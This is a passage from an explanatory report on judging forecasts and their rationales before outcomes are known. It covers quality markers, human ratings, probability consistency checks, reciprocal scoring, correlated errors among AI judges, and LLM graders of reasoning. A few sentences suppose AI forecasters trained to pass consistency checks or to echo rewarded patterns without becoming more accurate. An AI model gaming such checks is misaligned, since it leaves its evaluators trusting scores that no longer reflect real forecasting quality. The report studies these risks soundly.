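That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in Team Dynamics. There the researchers ranked the forecasts on each question from least to most accurate, which leaves as much room for improvement at the top as at the bottom. Average rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.07 across the lowest three groups but by only 0.01 across the middle three and the top three. Perhaps serious mistakes are easier to see in a short rationale than the things that make a forecast excellent, such as knowing a country well. But when the researchers sorted the same rationales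 by human ratings instead, accuracy rose by 0.03 in both the middle and the top groups, so the raters had noticed something that the composite did not capture.

The same limit appeared when the researchers used EQMs to improve a crowd forecast. They took the first thirty forecasts on a question and kept the ten or twenty that scored best on each indicator. Choosing by the forecaster's average composite improved the crowd's accuracy in several comparisons, but choosing by each forecast's own composite did little, because it mainly removed bad forecasts, which have little influence on a median anyway.

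An organisation could therefore send a rationale back to its author because of a low score, but it would be a mistake to treat a high score as a reason to believe the forecast.

### What human readers reward

In the last year of ACE, forecasters read selected rationales written by people on a parallel platform and rated them for usefulness. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, tested whether the highly rated rationales were useful. A rationale's rating correlated at 0.45 with readers changing their own forecasts after reading it, but at only 0.01 with those changes improving their accuracy. The length of a rationale, measured as the square root of its word count, correlated at 0.59 with its rating and at 0.02 with improved accuracy.

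That study measured whether a rationale helped its readers. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues used ratings from the same year to test whether a rationale's rating predicted the accuracy of its writer's own forecast. They analyzed 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings each. The average rating had a correlation of 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for EQMs. Longer rationales tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.62), but length was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.03).

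The readers tended to like features that went with accuracy, such as concrete, factual writing, and to dislike gut feeling and oversimplification. But they gave some features too much weight and others too little. In a model of their ratings, length had the largest weight, and extreme confidence, the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast, had almost none.

Disagreement among the readers is not the main reason for the weak result. Two readers' ratings correlated at only 0.33, but each rationale had about eleven ratings on average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of eleven ratings a reliability of about 0.84, so even perfectly reliable ratings would have correlated with accuracy at only about 0.08. Adding more readers would not remove their shared preference for long rationales.

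Ratings predicted accuracy better when they were averaged for each forecaster. Among 409 people with at least one rated rationale, a person's average rating correlated with accuracy at 0.26. Among the 141 people with at least ten, the correlation was 0.40. EQMs correlated with accuracy at 0.50 for the same 141 people, but the difference between 0.40 and 0.50 could be due to chance (p = .097).

The comparison also favored the EQM weights, which the researchers had fitted to accuracy in the first three seasons. The readers were rating usefulness and adherence to the CHAMPS KNOW checklist, and nobody had shown them which features correlated with accuracy. A fairer test would ask people to predict accuracy and let them practice on data from the same three seasons.

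Team Dynamics casts further doubt on the idea that people are simply bad at judging accuracy from rationales. It asked people to rate how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts. These ratings correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at 0.19, slightly higher than the 0.16 for EQMs, even though length was again the best predictor of a high rating (0.53). It is unclear why people did so much better than in ACE, because the questions, the forecasters, the form of the forecasts and the instructions to raters all differed. EQMs were still better at predicting forecasters' overall accuracy, so an organisation might use both EQMs and human ratings.

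### How much of the signal comes from the forecast itself?

The human readers in ACE saw the rationale but not the probability, while GPT-4o saw both. This difference could explain much of the gap between 0.07 and 0.23.

The probability alone can reveal a lot about how accurate a forecast will be, even to someone who hasn't read the rationale. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster gives it 70%, anyone who knows a little about the subject can guess that the forecaster will probably do badly. GPT-4o could make the same guess, which could influence its scores for overconfidence or oversimplification. Some patterns also can't be scored without seeing the probability. The pattern with the largest weight at both levels, for example, is whether the forecast matches the rationale.

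The older text measures had no access to the probability either, unless the forecaster mentioned it in the rationale. They reached 0.06 per forecast, almost the same as the human readers. But they are also much cruder than an LLM, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tried six variations of their prompt, such as shuffling the patterns or asking for two score levels instead of three, but all six included the probability. The obvious experiment is to score the rationales again without it. If the correlation stayed near 0.19, the signal would come from the reasoning. If it fell to 0.08, most of the signal would come from the probability, or from how well the probability matched the rationale. Researchers could also fit a model to only the question and the probability, to see how well it predicts accuracy without the rationale.

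Using the forecast probability is fair, since the ministry will have it too. A rationale that calls a pandemic very unlikely next to a forecast of 60% should be checked again, whatever the explanation. But this check detects contradictions, and a consistent forecaster can still be wrong. If most of the composite's predictive power came from such contradictions, it would be a weaker measure of an argument's soundness than the list of sixty reasoning patterns suggests.

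GPT-4o might also have memorized the outcomes of the ACE questions, which resolved years before its training data ended. Team Dynamics mostly removes this worry. Its questions resolved in the summer of 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff of October 2023, and the weights came from ACE without retraining. The model still had access to people's numerical forecasts, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rationale contributed.

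### Short rationales by people

The median ACE rationale was 35 words long, which leaves little room for evidence, alternatives or calculations. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. The researchers dropped one pattern, breaking a problem into parts and estimating each, because it almost never occurred. There has therefore been little opportunity to test whether EQMs can grade a long argument, such as a ten-page assessment of pandemic risk.

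The number of rationales also makes the evidence look broader than it is. ACE had 368 questions in the main analysis and Team Dynamics had only 24. Thousands of rationales on the same question all depend on one outcome, so a single surprising result among the 24 could noticeably shift the Team Dynamics correlations, however small their p-values are. ACE questions stayed open for weeks or months, not fifteen years.

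People wrote all the rationales, and most had no reason to imitate the patterns. A person who mentions the time left before a deadline has probably thought about it. An AI system may mention it in every rationale because its developer asked it to. The pattern would then no longer separate good forecasts from bad ones. The weights would at least need to be refitted on rationales written by AI.

### When training changed the writing but not the accuracy

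Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. The exception is an appendix by Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, which uses the random assignment of ACE forecasters to probability training. It compares 214 newcomers who took the training with 199 who did not, over three seasons.

The course led forecasters to write longer rationales (an average of 42.5 words, against 29.0 without training) and to score higher on statistical reasoning, combining statistics with causes, following best practices, using easily available news or data, and writing factually. The differences in scores remained after the researchers adjusted for length. The researchers see this as evidence that EQMs detect real changes in reasoning and not just effort. This interpretation is reasonable because the course taught several of these techniques.

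But the trained forecasters were no more accurate than the untrained ones, with average standardised scores of −0.12 and −0.13 respectively. The analysis was too small to rule out a modest benefit like those training produced among the tournament's more active forecasters. Still, a grader who rewarded the five patterns would have preferred the trained group's rationales without selecting more accurate forecasts.

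The EQM composite might not have produced that mistake, because it gives no weight to four of the five patterns that training improved and almost none to the fifth, statistical reasoning. It depends much more on avoiding oversimplification, keeping the numerical forecast consistent with the written rationale, and paying attention to time. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether teaching forecasters to raise their composite scores would make them more accurate. A developer who wants to train an AI system on EQMs would need to test that directly.

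## Can a forecast be checked without knowing its outcome?

A reader who grades a rationale looks at one forecast on its own. The reader can also compare that forecast with the same forecaster's answers to related questions, or with other forecasters' answers to the same question. Neither comparison requires knowing the outcome, so the health ministry could make both this spring, fifteen years before its pandemic question resolves.

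### Rules that related forecasts must obey

A consistency check tests whether related forecasts obey the rules of probability. Suppose the ministry asks its AI system more questions in separate conversations that don't include its earlier answer of 12%. The answers should follow three simple rules.

- **Complements:** the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must sum to 100%. If the system gives 80% to there being no pandemic that kills more than ten million people, its two answers sum to only 92%.
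- **Partitions:** if exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities must sum to 100%.
- **Nested events:** an event can't be more likely than another event that it implies. A pandemic that kills more than fifty million people also kills more than ten million, so its probability can't exceed 12%.

If a forecaster breaks the rules of probability, a bettor can profit whatever happens. This assumes the forecaster will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if an event occurs, pricing each at the event's forecast probability. If the forecaster gives a pandemic a 12% chance and no pandemic an 80% chance, the bettor can buy both tickets for 92 cents. Exactly one pays $1, so the bettor gains 8 cents.

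Suppose the forecaster assigns probabilities to two nested events, giving 12% to more than ten million deaths but 15% to more than fifty million. The bettor buys a ticket on the first event from the forecaster for 12 cents and sells the forecaster a ticket on the second for 15 cents, which leaves the bettor with 3 cents.

| Deaths in the worst pandemic | Bettor receives | Bettor pays out | Profit, with the 3 cents |
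|---|---|---|---|
| Ten million or fewer | $0 | $0 | $0.03 |
| Between ten and fifty million | $1 | $0 | $1.03 |
| More than fifty million | $1 | $1 | $0.03 |

Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Even if nobody bets, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, because true probabilities never allow a Dutch book. The check also gives a minimum size for the error. Answers of 12% and 80% fall 8 points short of 100%, so at least one of them is off by 4 points or more. The check can't give a maximum, because even a pair that sums to exactly 100% could be far from the true probabilities.

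### Repairing inconsistent probabilities

One way to repair inconsistent forecasts is to replace them with the closest consistent set, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Suppose exactly one of four hypotheses is true, and an analyst gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. These sum to 1.2, so the repair has to remove 0.2. One large change adds more to the sum of squares than several small changes with the same total, so the best repair subtracts 0.05 from each probability, giving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25.

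This repair always reduces the total squared error. If the first hypothesis is true, the squared errors sum to 0.98 before the repair (0.64 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09) and 0.97 after it. The total falls by the same 0.01 whichever hypothesis is true, although a single forecast can get worse. If the third hypothesis is true, lowering its forecast from 0.40 to 0.35 increases that forecast's error, but the combined error of the other three falls by more.

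In the experiment on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the 50 intelligence analysts who had to work out a man's tribe made large errors of this kind. Repairing their probabilities cut their average error by 35%, from 23 percentage points to 15. However, the same repair cut the error of randomly generated probabilities by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. An analyst who had ignored all the evidence and given each tribe 25% would have been off by only 13.5 points. The repair removed the error caused by totals far above 100%, but it could not make up for what the analysts had failed to learn from the evidence.

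The researchers also tried averaging the repaired probabilities with less weight on analysts whose original answers were further from consistent. Someone who had answered 50% for all four tribes counted about 8% as much as a perfectly consistent analyst. The weighted average was slightly less accurate than a plain one. Similar weights had helped in earlier research on general-knowledge questions, such as who first walked on the moon. The researchers suggest that consistent answers to those questions came from people who knew the facts, whereas the tribe task gave everyone the same facts.

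### Are consistent language models more accurate?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, December 2024) was the first broad test on language models. It compared ten consistency checks with Brier scores, using forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with and without instructions to reason step by step. The questions with known outcomes were 242 from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. The paper left out any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, because very bad forecasters would have made the correlations look stronger.

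They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market where prices move as the bettor trades. If a forecaster gives *p* to an event and *q* to its complement, the profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

For forecasts of 50% and 60%, this comes to 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for a failed check. For 89% and 1%, it comes to 0.057. Each pair's sum is ten points away from 100%, but a bettor can profit more from mistakes about events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.

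The table shows how strongly some of the violations correlated with Brier scores. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on P(A and B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complements | 0.60 | −0.36 |
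| Nested events | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Limits on P(A or B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best. If the ministry's system gives a 12% chance of a pandemic and a 50% chance of a vaccine within a year if a pandemic occurs, it should give a 6% chance of both happening. This check may be more informative partly because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the complement check but fails the conditional one, which would require an answer of 25% for both events happening.

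These correlations have few data points, because each point is a forecaster and the forecasters come from only eight models. The correlations may also arise because better models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues compared Brier scores with the models' error rates on a multiple-choice test of college subjects, and found correlations of 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below the figures for all ten checks combined. Consistency might therefore help distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but not help choose between two strong ones.

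Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate either. The researchers repaired forecasts from GPT-4o-mini, a small model, by moving them to the prices an ideal bettor would have chosen. This improved the forecasts on the checks used for the repair, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks.

They also published 3,000 checks built from questions that resolve no later than 2028. Developers can run these checks today, but they won't know whether the results predict accuracy over that period until the questions resolve.

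### When a model repairs the forecasts

The most detailed test of repair is in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, by Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 web search and 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, the benchmark described earlier. Another AI model expanded each question into a cluster of about seven by adding related ones, including its complement, nested versions and, where possible, the other members of a partition. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately.

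The forecasts were badly inconsistent. Each complementary pair should have totaled 100%, but the root-mean-square gap was about 22 percentage points. The researchers then tried several methods of making the forecasts in each cluster consistent, and scored each method on the original questions only.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in complement and partition violations | Change in nested-event violations |
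|---|---|---|---|
| Closest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model, with the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model, no reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, no related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

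The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. Moving the forecasts to the closest consistent set also removed them all, but improved accuracy only a little. The guarantee from the four-hypothesis example covers the total error of a whole cluster, so the forecast for the original question can still get worse.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The closest consistent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this change improves both forecasts. But if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it worse. The numbers alone don't show which forecast to trust, but the reasoning behind them might, since one rationale may rely on recent polls and the other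 on the state of the economy.

The trained model could use this information. It was Qwen3.6, a small open model trained on earlier ForecastBench questions with known outcomes. The training gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. Without access to the reasoning, the model lost most of its gain in accuracy, a difference that chance is very unlikely to explain (p = 0.0002).

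By contrast, dropping the reward for consistency did not remove the accuracy gain, and neither did replacing the related questions with ten forecasts of the same question. The small differences between these versions and the full method could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70 and p = 0.78). The full method does improve both consistency and accuracy, as Yuan and colleagues say, but the gain in accuracy seems to have come from learning how to use the reasoning rather than from making the forecasts consistent.

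The result also bears on a question the Explanation Quality Markers left open, whether a rationale has predictive value beyond the probability that comes with it. Here it clearly did. But the rationales also listed facts for and against each outcome, so the trained model may have used those facts to make a better forecast of its own, without judging whether GPT-5.1 had argued well.

### Consistent and ignorant

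A set of forecasts must be consistent to be entirely correct, but consistency is far from enough. For example, a novelist could write a detailed history of the years to 2041, then assign a probability of 100% to every event in the book and 0% to everything else. These forecasts would be consistent even if the novelist knew nothing about pandemics.

An inconsistent forecaster can also be more accurate than a consistent one. If the true chance of a pandemic is 10%, someone who says 10% for a pandemic and 85% for no pandemic is inconsistent but much closer to the truth than someone who says 50% for both. The ministry could reasonably send contradictory forecasts back for correction, but it should not choose between two AI systems on consistency alone, especially if their developers have trained them to pass the checks.

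### Scoring a forecast against other forecasts

The second kind of comparison uses other forecasters' answers to the same question. In proxy scoring, the average forecast of a group stands in for the missing outcome. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed for questions that nobody can resolve, divides forecasters into two teams and scores each person against the median of the other team. If a forecaster says *p* and the other team's median is *m*, the score is

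(*p* − *m*)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose the five members of the other team assign the ministry's pandemic probabilities of 6%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 40%, so the median is 15%. A forecast of 12% scores 0.0009, and a forecast of 30% scores 0.0225.

The argument for reporting an honest belief under this rule, instead of guessing what other people think, is that a forecaster who expects the other team to be skilled and hard-working has no better guess of its median than their own best estimate of the truth. Suppose the other team's median equals the true probability *q* plus a shared error *b* and some random noise that averages zero. The expected score of a forecast *p* is then (*p* − *q* − *b*)² plus the variance of the noise. The best forecast is therefore *q* + *b*, which equals *q*, as with the Brier score, only if there is no shared error. Otherwise, a forecaster gets the best score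 by making the same mistake as everyone else.

Rewarding agreement can also discourage people from using what only they know. Lehmann (2024) describes a game in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* in which two players win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

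Peer prediction is meant to score answers without a known outcome by treating each answer as evidence about the others. A reviewer who likes a paper has some reason to expect that other reviewers will like it too. The organiser converts the reviewer's verdict into a probability that another reviewer will approve the paper, then scores that probability against that reviewer's actual verdict. The organiser has to know what reviewers believed beforehand and how they change their minds, which is rarely realistic. A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, avoids part of this problem by also asking people to predict how others will answer.

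### Do these scores track accuracy?

The best evidence is for reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for accuracy, those in the second for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and those in the third by lottery.

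On the main measure, the reciprocal group and the group rewarded for accuracy had almost identical median errors (−0.52 and −0.53 in standardised units, where lower is better). Both did better than the lottery group (−0.34). On a second measure, which used the whole range of values people thought possible, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03) but clearly better than the lottery group.

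This is encouraging, but the panel made the test easier than a real fifteen-year question would be. The 17 superforecasters competed for an accuracy prize, so participants were predicting forecasts tied to real outcomes. Lehmann points out that participants may also have assumed the panel knew much better than they did. Two ordinary teams predicting each other's forecasts would have neither advantage.

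The experiment also tested reciprocal scoring as an incentive, and people who expected this kind of score made better forecasts than people who expected none. The ministry, however, would want to use the score to decide which of several finished forecasts to believe. For that, it needs evidence that forecasts closer to the panel's are more accurate (criterion validity).

In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters estimate how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the US. The teams' medians were fairly similar. Since nobody can observe what would have happened under each policy, this agreement is evidence of reliability but not of accuracy. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method for long-range scenarios and even for judging how insightful an explanation is.

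Evidence for the other methods is thinner. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 of them, cites one experiment on unlikely events in which proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. Peer prediction did badly in its first experimental test, in which players repeated a simple game. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and they were less truthful than people paid a fixed fee. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the game made cheating easy and honest answers took no effort. Still, Lehmann concludes the evidence is too weak to recommend any of these methods for practical use yet.

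### When the forecasters share an error

Karger and colleagues anticipated several ways reciprocal scoring could fail. In one example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. If all three lazily answer zero, none of them can gain by doing the work. The researchers' remedies include recruiting people with strong track records and keeping team membership secret so that friends can't coordinate.

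Copies of one AI model can make the same error without coordinating. If the ministry puts ten copies on each team and they all assume that a vaccine will arrive within three months, both medians may be 12% even if the true probability is 30%. Every copy would get a perfect score, and a different system that correctly forecast 30% would get the worst score, 0.0324.

Larger teams won't help if their members are alike. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. But 50 copies of a model that all search in the same way will tend to find it or miss it together. If they always do, the team still has a 90% chance of missing it.

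Using models from different companies reduces the problem less than one might expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. This figure overstates the problem, because Spiro measured errors against outcomes of 0 or 1. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error, so even two forecasters who knew every true probability would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is more worrying. These are old models, and newer ones may have different biases.

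Shared outcome noise is less of an issue when AI models act as judges on questions with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two AI responses and compared their mistakes. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

judges whose errors are unrelated. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five.

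The stronger models made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they counted as about 1.4 independent judges. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

The evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether the judges come from the same model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found about as much between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three versions of Gemini (0.40). However, two judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Changing the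 style of the prompt made no measurable difference. A different type of judge may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors between language models and AI models built for making decisions.

Shared errors can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

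The ministry could choose forecasters that differ from one another. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested every allowed way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four different models. Removing Grok 4 hurt it most, even though Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were so similar that removing just one of them barely hurt performance.

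Judges need to be accurate as well as different from one another. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the group's independent evidence roughly doubled, from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and how much their mistakes overlap. For forecasts, those examples have to be questions whose outcomes are known, and the ministry has none that AI systems answered fifteen years ago.

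## How well do AI graders judge reasoning written by AI?

Software can grade a mathematical proof with near certainty if the proof is written in a formal language. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a line only if it follows from the axioms or earlier lines by a permitted rule. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). If they wrote the sum as 2mn instead, the checker would reject that line.

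A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how well it reads or whether anyone will use the theorem. Some mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 came with machine-checked proofs, so people could tell whether the reasoning was sound without waiting for an application. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

AI systems write their forecasts in ordinary prose, which proof checkers can't process. Another AI model can evaluate it, but that evaluation is only a judgment. The most precise tests of such judgments also come from mathematics.

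### Grading a solution step by step

A process reward model is an AI model that scores each step of a solution, not just the final answer. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or to train the model that writes them. To build one, they need many examples of good and bad steps, which people can label, but slowly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an automatic method, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed after step three but only 2 of 16 after step four, step four probably contains a mistake.

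The standard test is ProcessBench. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the grader receives a maths problem and a worked solution, and must either identify the first wrong step or say there is none. The usual score is the harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), of the grader's accuracy on flawed solutions (*a*) and its accuracy on sound ones (*b*). A grader that approves everything scores zero. One that judges 40% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones correctly scores 55, compared with a plain average of 65.

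A grader's performance depends heavily on the quality of the step labels it is trained on. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the grader with the best overall result on ProcessBench was trained on a large additional set of step labels, while one trained on pseudo-labels, which are less reliable substitutes, did very badly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives more reason to think graders can be trained without labels. Its reward model learned from a language model's own judgments of which solutions contain errors, and improved on those judgments, especially for harder problems.

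*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these skills extend beyond mathematics, using 3,595 AI-written solutions to problems in science and logic. Three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The first two columns of the table give harmonic means. The last two cover only the flawed solutions in science and logic.

| Grader | Maths | Science and logic | Missed the first error | Objected too early |
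|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83 | 64 | 24% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 55 | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 50 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78 | 37 | 57% | 17% |
| VersaPRM | 52 | 34 | 54% | 20% |

The first three are general language models and the last two are process reward models. All of them did worse outside mathematics, and even Gemini found the exact faulty step in only about half of the flawed solutions. The reward models mostly missed errors, while GPT-5.5 often marked a correct step as wrong. More thinking time raised GPT-5.5's average from 50 to 59 but hardly helped Gemini. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

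Longer solutions seem harder to grade. Across the nine subjects in the benchmark, Gemini's score correlates at −0.80 with the average number of steps in a solution. It did worst on deductive logic, the subject closest to formal proof, where solutions averaged 21 steps. The subjects also differ in other ways, and a longer solution offers more chances to pick the wrong step. Still, the correlation is a reason for caution about using an AI model to grade a ten-page risk assessment.

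The benchmark also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The researchers discarded about 15% of the solutions, either because the human graders could not reach a majority or because they found no error in a solution with a wrong answer.

### Steps that are neither right nor wrong

Suppose the health ministry's AI system explains its 12% forecast of a pandemic in three steps:

1. Three pandemics have each killed more than ten million people since 1900.
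2. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next fifteen years is 30%.
3. Vaccines now arrive much faster than they used to, so the chance is 12%.

The first step is mostly a question of fact, although the count depends on how one estimates deaths and whether a slow epidemic such as HIV/AIDS qualifies. A grader can check the second step with a calculator, since three events in 126 years give 1 − e^(−15 × 3/126), or 30%. The third step requires weighing evidence. Faster vaccines are a reason to go below 30%, but both 20% and 8% are logically consistent with that. A grader can therefore call the step poorly supported but can't show that it is invalid.

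AI forecasters often differ in this way. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduce Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark. They gave several models the same ten news sources and the same market prices for a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both mentioned that Al Hilal had lost an important player and that Real Madrid had line-up problems and was adjusting to new tactics. The market gave Real Madrid a 74% chance of winning, while GPT-4o gave it 70% and Gemini gave it 79%.

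The automatic labels for mathematical steps are also hard to apply here, because they require a known answer and the ministry's question won't have one until 2041. Researchers could use questions that have already resolved, but luck would distort the labels. If an event with a 10% chance happened, the method would reward any step that had mistakenly raised the forecast towards 60%. A grader trained on these labels would learn outcome bias unless the data included enough questions for the luck to average out.

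### Prophet Arena's judge

An LLM judge can grade how well an argument weighs evidence without calling it valid or invalid. In Prophet Arena, Claude Sonnet 4 scores each rationale from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The table shows what the rubric requires for a 5 and the average scores of GPT-5 with a lot of reasoning, GPT-5 with very little reasoning, and a weaker model. The last row gives their accuracy on the whole benchmark.

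| Dimension | What earns a 5 | GPT-5, high | GPT-5, minimal | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | A direct, authoritative source for every fact | 3.69 | 3.69 | 2.97 |
| Evidence | Every critical piece of evidence, ranked by importance | 3.66 | 3.64 | 2.88 |
| Combining the evidence | Clear steps, with a justified numerical weight for each item | 4.14 | 3.26 | 2.29 |
| Uncertainty | Several specific uncertainties and their effect on the probabilities | 3.94 | 3.90 | 2.87 |
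| Link to the forecast | Every probability derivable from the evidence and weights | 3.97 | 3.58 | 2.37 |
| *Brier score* | | 0.184 | 0.188 | 0.219 |

The better models scored similarly on sources, evidence and uncertainty, and differed mainly in how they combined the evidence and turned it into a probability. Yang and colleagues conclude that once a model can find and extract evidence, further progress in forecasting depends on better reasoning.

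Results from the two GPT-5 settings cast some doubt on this. More reasoning raised the score for combining evidence by 0.88 points, a large gain on this scale, but the Brier scores differ by only 0.004, less than the margin of error of either score. The extra reasoning may have had little room to improve the forecasts, because every model saw the current market price, and models that saw only the price did almost as well as those that also had news.

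The rubric may also reward false precision. The match forecasts came from rough judgments about an injury and a new coach. A model that attached invented weights to these facts could score higher than one that presented its forecast as a guess.

### Agreement with people is not accuracy

To check the judge, people scored 170 of the rationales with the same rubric, without knowing which model wrote each one or how the judge had scored it. On average, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the dimension, and more than 94% were within one point.

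A judge could get figures almost this good without reading the rationales. If people gave half of the rationales a 3 and the other half a 4, a judge that gave every rationale a 4 would be off by 0.5 on average and never by more than one point. Yang and colleagues don't report a correlation, which would show whether the judge and the people prefer the same rationales. They also don't report how closely two people agree with each other, which would be the natural standard of comparison.

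Perfect agreement with human graders would show only that an AI judge applies the rubric as people do, not that its marks correlate with an external measure such as accuracy. In the ACE forecasting tournament, readers' ratings of a rationale had a correlation of only 0.07 with its accuracy. An AI judge that reproduced those ratings exactly would have the same correlation.

Yang and colleagues compare the judge's marks with accuracy only across models. For the eleven models with published marks, the average mark has a correlation of −0.87 with the Brier score, so models with higher marks tended to be more accurate. Much of the correlation comes from GPT-4o and two Llama models, which had much lower marks than the rest. Without them it is −0.61, which could easily be due to chance with only eight models. The comparison is also rough because the marks come from a sample of 100 events and the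 Brier scores from 1,367, about three-quarters of them in sports.

A strong model tends to write well and forecast well, so a judge could produce these correlations by recognising strong models. The ministry could then use the marks to choose an AI system, but not to decide which of its answers to trust. To test whether marks can identify trustworthy answers, researchers need to compare each forecast's mark with its outcome, as they have done with Explanation Quality Markers. Yang and colleagues have not published such a test, although it would take little extra work because Prophet Arena stores every rationale and eventually records every outcome.

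### Comments on analysts' drafts

An AI grader can also comment on a draft while the author is still writing it. IARPA, the agency that sponsored the ACE tournament, announced a programme for this in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) and planned to invest in it for nearly four years. IARPA's *REASON* page compares the software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. The software is meant to suggest evidence that an analyst has missed, including evidence against the conclusion, and to point out strengths and weaknesses in the argument. For the assessment of Norland's vaccine exports, it might suggest checking how many governments that drafted such bans went on to impose them.

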